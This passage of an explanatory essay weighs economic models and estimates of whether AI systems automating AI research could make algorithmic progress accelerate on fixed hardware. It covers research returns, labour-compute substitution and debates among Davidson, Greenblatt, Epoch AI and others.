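Whitfill and Wu's paper contains an argument for a θ of zero. In the second version of their model, the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest model. A better training algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, but the company also uses that algorithm to train a more capable model on the same chips. A full-size trial therefore takes the same share of the chips as before, so a higher A doesn't allow more trials. If trials a thousandth of the size are informative, the company can run a thousand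 times as many, but that number still doesn't grow as A rises.

The company doesn't have to train the largest model it can. It could hold capability fixed for a while, train models at that level with less and less compute, and run more experiments each month. This works if the lessons from one level of capability carry over to the next. Otherwise, the company only gets more efficient at making models it could already make.

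Another, simpler reason to doubt that θ is exactly 1 is that most experiments are training runs, while AI systems doing research need compute to run. A method for running a model on fewer chips doesn't reduce the compute needed to train one, so the compute needed for AI thinking could fall faster than the compute needed for experiments. The gap would narrow if more experiments consisted of running models, for example to produce training data.

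### From the number of researchers to their ability

Counting copies leaves out the possibility that AI researchers get better as well as cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put capability into the loop. Better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI raises research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

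The first term is r. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%. A 1% rise in A changes the rate of improvement by 1 − β percent directly, and by λ times the product of the second and third terms through AI research. Progress accelerates if these add up to more than 1%. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives the condition.

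The earlier results are special cases of this equation. When AI copies are the only labour and labour is the only input, the second and third terms multiply to 1. If σ is 1 and only thinking gets cheaper, they multiply to labour's share. If σ is below 1 and experiments don't get cheaper, their product falls towards zero.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer this form because nobody knows how people, AI systems and experiments combine, and the condition needs only the response, which could be measured. But a measured response applies only to the time of measurement, so a forecaster still needs some view about σ and θ to say whether it will last. On the rough figures available to Cunningham and colleagues, the product is currently too small for acceleration but seems to be growing.

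The third term could also shrink. They give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. On fixed hardware, better algorithms then raise capability only until A equals training compute. They take this possibility seriously because of evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. But companies may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

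### Partial automation and several kinds of research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds tasks that AI cannot do to the same Jones equation, and these tasks put a ceiling on research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (a different quantity from σ) is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the human researchers could do alone when AI can perform 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can perform 99%.

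In this model, the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, whereas a ceiling set by fixed experiment compute rises only if experiments need less compute. An explosion requires both the ceiling and the output of AI researchers per unit of compute to grow fast enough. Each has its own version of the r > 1 condition, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks quickly. The model leaves out experiment compute, which might behave like a task that never becomes automatable.

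Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version with two stocks, training efficiency and running efficiency, each of which helps research on the other. Suppose a 1% rise in either stock raises its own rate of improvement by 0.9% and the other's by 0.2%. Growth in either stock alone would fade because 0.9 is below 1, but growth in the two together accelerates because a 1% rise in both raises each rate of improvement by 1.1%. A forecaster who estimates r for one kind of research at a time can miss this acceleration.

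Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to a network of research sectors across the economy. Progress in one sector raises research productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The other sectors and the extra spending contribute to this result, so it does not describe software progress on fixed hardware alone. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

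### What each comparison implies

The table lists the parameters and the values each comparison suggests. The comparisons differ most on σ, labour's share and θ. They give much less guidance on r, which varies widely even within software.

| Symbol | Meaning | Software-like comparison | Experimental-science comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | How much faster improvements arrive when more research effort is applied at once | Closer to 1, because researchers can try many small changes side by side | Lower, because many researchers compete to choose a few affordable experiments |
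| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | Differs widely between kinds of software | Positive, as in farming and drug research |
| r = λ/β | Percentage rise in A that eventually follows a 1% rise in research effort | On either side of 1, and it decides the forecast | On either side of 1, but a value above 1 may not be enough |
| σ | How easily research labour replaces experiment compute | Above 1 | Below 1 |
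| s | Labour's share when σ is 1 | Close to 1 | Small, perhaps a third |
| θ | Percentage fall in the cost of an experiment when A rises by 1% | Makes little difference, since labour can stand in for experiments | Can decide the forecast: at 0 progress fades, and at 1 the condition is r > 1 |
| Response of effort to capability | Percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1% | Stays high as AI improves | Falls as AI researchers wait for chips |
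| Response of capability to efficiency | Percentage rise in capability when A rises by 1% | Steady, because gains found in small models carry over | Falls if new algorithms pay off only in larger training runs |

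## Estimating the returns to research effort

AI research can speed itself up on fixed hardware only if r exceeds 1. Forecasters estimate r from the record of a field in which people did the research, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Researchers measure AI's growth with continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, because annual percentages work badly for anything that grows this fast. Something that doubles every year grows at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and something that triples grows at ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

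Cunningham and colleagues estimate growth in research effort by averaging the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of research spending. They use these weights because a sensible company moves money between chips and staff until another dollar buys the same progress either way. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If companies don't spend this way, the shares reflect only what they believe each input is worth.

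### Why growth has to be steady

The Jones equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. It follows that

yearly percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

When efficiency grows at a steady pace, the left side is zero and the division gives exactly r. The division overestimates r when growth is slowing down and underestimates it when growth is speeding up.

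The error can be large. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and a field's research effort has long grown by 50% a year and its efficiency by 60%. Then funding tightens and effort grows by only 10%. Efficiency still grows by more than 50% over the next year, because the field has at least as many researchers as before and new ideas become harder to find only gradually. Dividing that year's efficiency growth by its effort growth gives an estimate of r above 5.

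### Ordinary industries

Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy give a low estimate of r. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014. Research effort, which they measured as research spending divided by the wages of educated workers, grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32 if λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation, with random noise added, to the same data and got 0.25.

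They also found only weak evidence that this research effort drove productivity at all. They could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that extra researchers made no difference (p = 0.13). An r of about 0.3 is therefore credible only to someone who already has other reasons to think the measured research mattered.

The value of r can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computing hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times, which corresponds to an r of 7. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about 5. Both may be too high, but r still seems to be far above 1 for chips, even though research effort has had to grow enormously to keep progress going.

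### Software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The table compares estimates from simple division with their fitted values. Brackets show standard errors for chess and the American economy, and 90% intervals for the others.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | r by division | r by fitting the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1948–2014 | Research spending ÷ wages | 0.27 | 0.25 (0.06) |
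| Chess | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 (0.15) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Division does worst on chess, even though chess has the best data. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. On the fitted values, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, 23% growth in testing would eventually support only about 19% growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved much faster than that, partly because of a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Division treats all of that growth as if it could last. Even the fitted value of 0.83 is only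 a little over one standard error below 1, so we can't be confident which side of the threshold chess is on.

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues combined a single average rate of progress with very loose starting assumptions, under which r could be almost anything between 0.03 and 38. The average rate narrows this range a great deal. But the starting assumptions also imply that efficiency and effort typically both grow exponentially, and a single average rate isn't enough to test that assumption. This helps explain why most of the fitted values are close to those from simple division. If division overstated r for computer vision as badly as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. Nobody has shown that it did, but the data don't rule it out.

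The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, rests on the weakest evidence. Erdil and colleagues combined a finding by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs to learn a task, not how much computing.

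All of these results also depend on who counts as a researcher. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so the narrow count gives a lower r.

### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson start from the r of 1.4 for computer vision, and report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found an equal or higher value for language models. They then raise r to account for two kinds of progress that training efficiency leaves out. Prompting, fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model might double r, and new abilities that older models could not provide at any price might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they halve to about 0.5 to 2 because the hardware would be fixed.

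Eth and Davidson give this range without a preferred value, and its geometric midpoint is exactly 1. The adjustments matter more than the data. Someone who accepts the halving but neither of the doublings would move from 1.4 to 0.7 and predict that progress fizzles out. Someone who accepts both doublings as well would get 2.8. Eth and Davidson argue for each adjustment, but they did not measure the size of any of them.

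They define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As long as effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so the two definitions agree.

### Ho and Whitfill's criticism

In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models from the number of published papers on language processing. Their central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and their 90% interval was above 1, but they explained why they didn't trust the result.

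Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which let a signal skip over layers, and that idea owes much to computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies also misses academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. But academics can rarely test ideas on the largest models, so their ideas may matter less to the companies.

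The output measure is no better. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress was constant. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

They also tried counting compute as an input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 and its staff at about 0.85. They put compute's share of research spending at 0.67, and growth in efficiency at 1.1. Their figures work out as follows:

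r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If staff were the only input, the same figures would give r = 1.1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.3, so counting compute brings r just below the threshold.

Holding compute fixed reduces returns much more. In the case that Ho and Whitfill consider, with σ equal to 1 and labour's share at a third, effective returns are a third of r, or about 0.32. They conclude that the same cut would bring all their estimates below 1. That is right for the central estimates, with computer vision and reinforcement learning both falling to about 0.5, but the top of the reinforcement learning interval falls only to 1.2. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on the compute share, which they think could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, giving effective returns from 0.40 down to 0.23.

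Proponents of an explosion have answers to this. If Davidson is right that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI thinking, the threefold cut disappears, and 0.96 is too close to 1 to settle the matter. Eth and Davidson add that plentiful AI labour would get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, choosing more informative trials and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. This is plausible, but a company can eliminate waste only once, so it might bring a few years of rapid progress without changing whether the growth can sustain itself.

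I think a better answer is that the two growth rates do not cover the same work, though that is hard to present as a defence of r. OpenAI also used its staff and chips for everything after pretraining, while the efficiency rate of 1.1 covers only the compute that training requires. The true rate of improvement could therefore be considerably higher. To overcome a threefold cut, though, efficiency would have to grow at a rate above 3.45, or about 30-fold a year.

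### The 2026 estimate

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the calculation in September 2026 with rounder numbers. They assumed that efficiency triples each year, and that staff and experiment compute do too:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

They call the whole calibration very rough, for several reasons. Headcounts include people who aren't researchers. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, and the efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study. Nobody outside the companies knows how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. That last input may be growing very fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If this input had a weight of just 5% and kept growing at that pace for a year, effort would grow at about 1.5 and r would be about 0.7. The division also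 requires steady growth, and growth would not be steady if AI had already begun to speed up AI research.

Even without these problems, rounding is enough to move r across the threshold. The study behind the efficiency figure found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Using 2.8 instead of the rounded figure of 3 lowers r to 1.04 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.95.

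Now keep the threefold gain and change the effort instead. Suppose that chips take two thirds of research spending and grow 3.3-fold a year, which is one recent estimate for the world's stock of AI chips. Estimates for the growth of staff at leading companies run from twofold to threefold a year. At the two ends of that range,

staff doubling: r = 1.10 ÷ (⅔ × 1.19 + ⅓ × 0.69) ≈ 1.07

staff tripling: r = 1.10 ÷ (⅔ × 1.19 + ⅓ × 1.10) ≈ 0.95

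The uncertainty about efficiency is larger. According to Eth and Davidson, the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. If effort triples each year, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, so even if everything else were known exactly, we would not know whether r was above 1.

### How fast efficiency is growing

Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency. The last column divides each by a threefold yearly growth in effort.

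| Yearly gain | What it covers | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of making a model | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process of making a model | 2.1 |

The threefold figure comes from a study that Epoch AI summarised in Ho and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study also found that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms over the previous decade. The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

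Other estimates are close to the first two rows of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices and training compute are different quantities, and the rate also seems to depend on model size.

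At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model had used so far to reach each level on an index of benchmark scores. That amount fell about 60-fold a year, which would make r about 3.7 if research effort tripled each year. This measure is close to the literal definition of algorithmic efficiency. But a company that is catching up knows its target is reachable and can learn from the answers of the models that got there first, so the effort that went into those models should count too, and the threefold growth doesn't include it.

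A rate that covers the whole process is better for estimating r than a pretraining rate, because the measured staff and chips work on the whole process. That favours 3.5 or 10 over 3. But 10 may partly reflect a burst of gains from reasoning models, like the jump in chess in 2020, rather than steady growth.

### Better data as a source of progress

These estimates define efficiency as the improvement left after accounting for compute, so better training data counts as better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured gain. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Qwen3 is better at the things people test because its developers trained it on more data relevant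 to those things.

Millidge points to Scale AI and Surge AI as a sign of how much companies care about data. Both supply labelled examples, and each earns around $1 billion a year, which he thinks comes mostly from AI companies. He guesses that this spending grows three- or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to be sure.

If that guess is right, adding data as an input hardly changes the result of the division, since data grows about as fast as the other inputs. But it does change the forecast for fixed hardware. Suppose half of a threefold yearly gain comes from data that outside experts write, and the supply of experts is fixed. Automated researchers would then add only to the other half, whose growth rate is 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by the same growth in effort gives 0.5.

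The result is different if AI systems can make the data themselves. Writing examples and designing practice tasks would then be ordinary research labour, and the gains would belong in r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes this view and defines software to include data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish pretraining data from data for later training. Filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain, because a company can remove the junk only once. Data for later training is easier to produce in quantity, and AI systems could help design it.

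The small amount of money spent on data is some evidence against Millidge. If data brought most of the progress while costing much less than compute, companies should be moving their budgets towards it until the gap closed. They may be doing so, given how fast he thinks spending on data is growing. Or the valuable part may be working out which data to use. Companies pay for that through salaries and experiments, so it already counts as research effort.

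## Estimating whether more thinking can replace more experiments

Most estimates of r are too close to 1 to settle whether research on fixed hardware would speed up or fade. The forecast then depends heavily on σ, because if σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. The only direct evidence on σ is what AI companies spend on chips and staff, and one statistical study of that spending. The other evidence comes from analogies with factories and arguments about how research works.

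### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown to investors, put its spending that year at $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure, which brought the total for research and development to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million. The largest run, for GPT-4.5, made up about $400 million of that, based on the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

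The guess about accounting matters little, since final runs would make up about 12% of the total with a one-year spread and about 8% with a three-year spread. It matters more that the other 90% or so includes synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released as well as trial runs, so the experiment compute (E) in the equations is an unknown part of it.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) had better data for *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They counted the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, where two of the three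 work.

| Developer | Research compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

Epoch AI concludes that copying the leaders does not remove the cost of experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai both spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A company behind the leaders should still need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. Of the two, only MiniMax has the higher final-run share this would predict. Its figure is uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated final-run compute belongs to one video model whose size Denain and Wu could place only within a tenfold range. Without the video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

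The first three rows are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments' share of the actual computation is smaller. The Olmo 3 row leaves out 4.9 million hours of data generation on a different type of chip. All of these figures may soon be out of date. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders don't know how it will divide that compute.

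In Olmo 3's pretraining, experiments used about twice as many chip-hours as the final runs. In each later stage they used more than ten times as many, because runs at those stages are small and the team tried many candidates. Experiments' overall share was 82%, up from about 50% for earlier models that Morrison and colleagues had studied. They attribute the rise to the extra stages, each of which has its own settings to test.

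People who favour the experimental-science comparison often cite these budget shares, which show that developers find experiments worth paying for but not how easily thinking could replace them. Two companies might both spend two thirds of their research budget on chips, yet one could manage with fewer chips and cleverer staff while the other could not. We could tell them apart only by watching how each responded to a change in the price of chips.

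### Using prices to estimate σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in this way. They assumed that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that produces the research effort it wants. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the constant-elasticity function then gives:

ln(E ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 1, the company buys ten times as much compute per researcher, and the split of its budget doesn't change. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and its compute spending per dollar of wages rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it buys only about three times as much, and its compute spending per dollar of wages falls by about two thirds. So, roughly, σ is above 1 if the share of the budget spent on chips rises as chips get cheaper, and below 1 if that share falls.

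Whitfill and Wu applied the test to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, comparing each company with itself over time. They took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They estimated wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

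They ran the test twice, with different assumptions about what researchers need. In the compute version, the second input is the amount of research compute. In the frontier-experiment version, it is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute.

The compute version gave a σ of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. The frontier-experiment version gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

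Both answers come from the same facts. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. If compute is what researchers need, then companies bought far more of it as it got cheaper, so σ is above 1. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each chip-hour cost less. If frontier experiments are what researchers need, then companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, so it must have been hard to replace, and σ is below 1.

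### Why the estimate is inconclusive

The table shows the estimates of σ for different samples and methods, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Compute version | Frontier-experiment version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
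| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the variants as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. In the middle column, however, the estimate from 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1, and calculating compute prices differently moves σ to the other side of the threshold. The sample is also tiny, with 27 observations by their count, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

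The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is almost certainly wrong. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, work other than final runs took about nine times as much compute as the final runs, nearly thirty times the ratio they assumed. A constant error would change only the constant in the equation, but a changing ratio would bias σ. At the Allen Institute, the ratio of development compute to final-run compute rose from about 1 to about 4.6 between one group of models and the next.

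The assumption distorts the frontier-experiment version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company runs the same number of frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits 98% of the variation. Once training compute is accounted for, the estimate of σ depends only on changes in staff numbers.

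The compute version has a different weakness. Companies bought more compute per employee as chips got cheaper, but in those years larger models also kept working better and investors kept offering more money. Cheaper chips may explain only part of the increase, in which case the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

Whitfill and Wu suggest one way to choose between the versions. If the compute version were right, accounting for training compute should not change its estimate of σ, but the estimate drops from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weak because they calculate research compute as a third of training compute, so accounting for training compute would remove most of the variation in compute per employee whichever version was right.

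Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that an experiment needs. If so, the effective price of compute fell much faster than rental prices did, which means the companies responded less to each percentage fall than it seemed, and σ in the compute version is lower. Accepting Davidson's argument is therefore a reason to be less confident that σ is above 1, but it also means that θ is 1, in which case a low σ no longer prevents an explosion.

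Whitfill and Wu ask readers to treat their results with caution, and they plan randomised trials. They later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who still write in a 2026 paper that experiment compute "could be a bottleneck" if it and AI capability are strong complements. One of the figures the group most wants from AI companies is how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models.

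### How high the ceiling is

When σ is below 1, the useful question is how high the ceiling is. With labour, experiment compute and research effort all measured in units of today's amounts, 1−s is compute's share today, and the ceiling is:

highest possible research effort = (1−s)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

The last column of the table uses Ho and Whitfill's figure of about two thirds for compute's share of research spending.

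| ρ | σ | Ceiling if compute's share is one half | Ceiling if compute's share is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Whitfill and Wu's variant of 0.89 still implies that thinking and experiments are complements, but with equal shares it allows research to go more than 300 times faster. Compute's share matters nearly as much. Two forecasters who agree on a σ of 0.83 could expect a maximum speedup of 32-fold or under eightfold, depending only on how much they think an extra chip adds to research today.

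Research speed also approaches the ceiling slowly. With equal shares and a σ of 0.83, increasing labour 100-fold makes research 6 times faster, 1,000-fold makes it 10 times faster, and a million-fold makes it 24 times faster. With a σ of 1, the same increases make research 10, 32 and 1,000 times faster.

### Davidson against Epoch AI

Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling in a post that Forethought quotes. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. But inputs often replace each other poorly in other parts of the economy, and they think this is evidence about AI research too. They cite Oberfield and Raval's σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, and say that with this value an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

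Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, was not sure how they arrived at tenfold. One way to get there is with the ceiling formula. With equal shares, a σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5. Growth would then stay above its starting rate only until A had risen fivefold if r is 1, or just under tenfold if r is 1.4.

Davidson thinks a ceiling this low is implausible. He imagines an AI company suddenly able to use trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could run much smaller experiments, choose and design them far better, and make every piece of code more efficient. He finds it hard to believe that all this would speed progress up less than tenfold, and even 30-fold seems somewhat low to him. Much of this has no equivalent in manufacturing. A company that makes washing machines can't learn what it needs by making a tiny one, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to overstate the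 bottleneck in AI research. The strength of this argument depends on whether small experiments give the same answers as large ones.

He also points out that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would also be smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their level of the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was a factor of 6, which is above the ceiling of 5 from the manufacturing estimate even without any additional researchers. If the guess is even roughly right, the manufacturing figure is wrong for AI research. But only eight people were surveyed, and they were judging a change that none of them had seen.

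He also objects that most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the forecast needs the effect of a thousandfold change or more. This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it is an equally good reason to distrust any other value, including his own. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses eventually reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding a way to do research with fewer experiments is itself a research problem, and testing it may take experiments.

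Davidson adds that AI progress needs only one route that avoids compute-heavy experiments, such as better tools around existing models or data that the models produce themselves. Researchers would then move to the kind of work where σ is highest. The argument works only if one of these routes yields a lot of progress before its gains run out.

A sceptic could reply that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which better algorithms don't increase. Davidson answers that this number has fallen worldwide over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. But if a company learns mainly from its own experiments, the relevant number is how many each leading company runs, and the leading companies may have kept that number up by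 spending more.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He thinks bottlenecks in this range would hardly matter early in an explosion. On the figures above, however, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. That forecast depends heavily on compute's share. With a σ of 0.83 and a share of two thirds, research could go at most 7.6 times faster. Starting from growth of 2.5-fold a year, a 100,000-fold gain would then take more than a year and a half, even if ideas never got harder to find.

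### One slow researcher with all of today's chips

Every ceiling in the table is relative to today's speed and assumes that labour and compute are roughly in balance today. Ryan Greenblatt objected to this assumption in his reply to Davidson. Imagine a company that has all of today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If labour and compute have equal shares in Bob's company and the ceiling is 4, billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only four times faster than Bob does alone. Real companies already progress far more than four times faster than Bob would.

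The mistake is giving Bob's company equal shares. If Bob replaced the 1,000 researchers at a real company with equal shares and a σ of 0.67, research effort would fall to about 1/2,500 of its former level, and could then rise about 10,000-fold before reaching the ceiling. A forecast of a low ceiling therefore needs evidence that labour and compute are in balance now, as well as evidence that σ is low.

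Greenblatt thinks that such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence, because the two inputs have grown at such different rates. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and labour by three or four. Suppose that compute has grown 10,000 times more than labour and that σ is 0.71. If the shares are equal today, compute's share in 2012 was about 98%, and doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up research by less than 2%, which seems false. If the shares were equal in 2012, compute's share is now about 2%, and companies have little reason to buy more chips, which also seems false.

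Davidson accepted that this counts against a low σ when the input is compute, and he moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. He did not accept that today's balance is only an assumption. Companies pay very high salaries and also buy as many chips as they can, so neither input can be nearly worthless to them. He thought the objection was weaker against the frontier-experiment version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has not grown by orders of magnitude and may even have fallen a little.

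Davidson guesses that research labour has grown about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and weaker hires. If the number of frontier experiments stayed the same, σ was 0.71, and labour and compute began with equal shares, compute's share would now be about 72%. This is close to the share of research money that companies seem to spend on compute, so the frontier-experiment version fits the record reasonably well. That version would allow a speed-up of only about 2.3 times.

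Greenblatt has a second thought experiment against ceilings that low. He imagines a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that it would make progress about ten times more slowly. By symmetry, he argues, a company whose staff thought ten times faster and were all as good as OpenAI's best researcher should make progress about ten times faster, or more.

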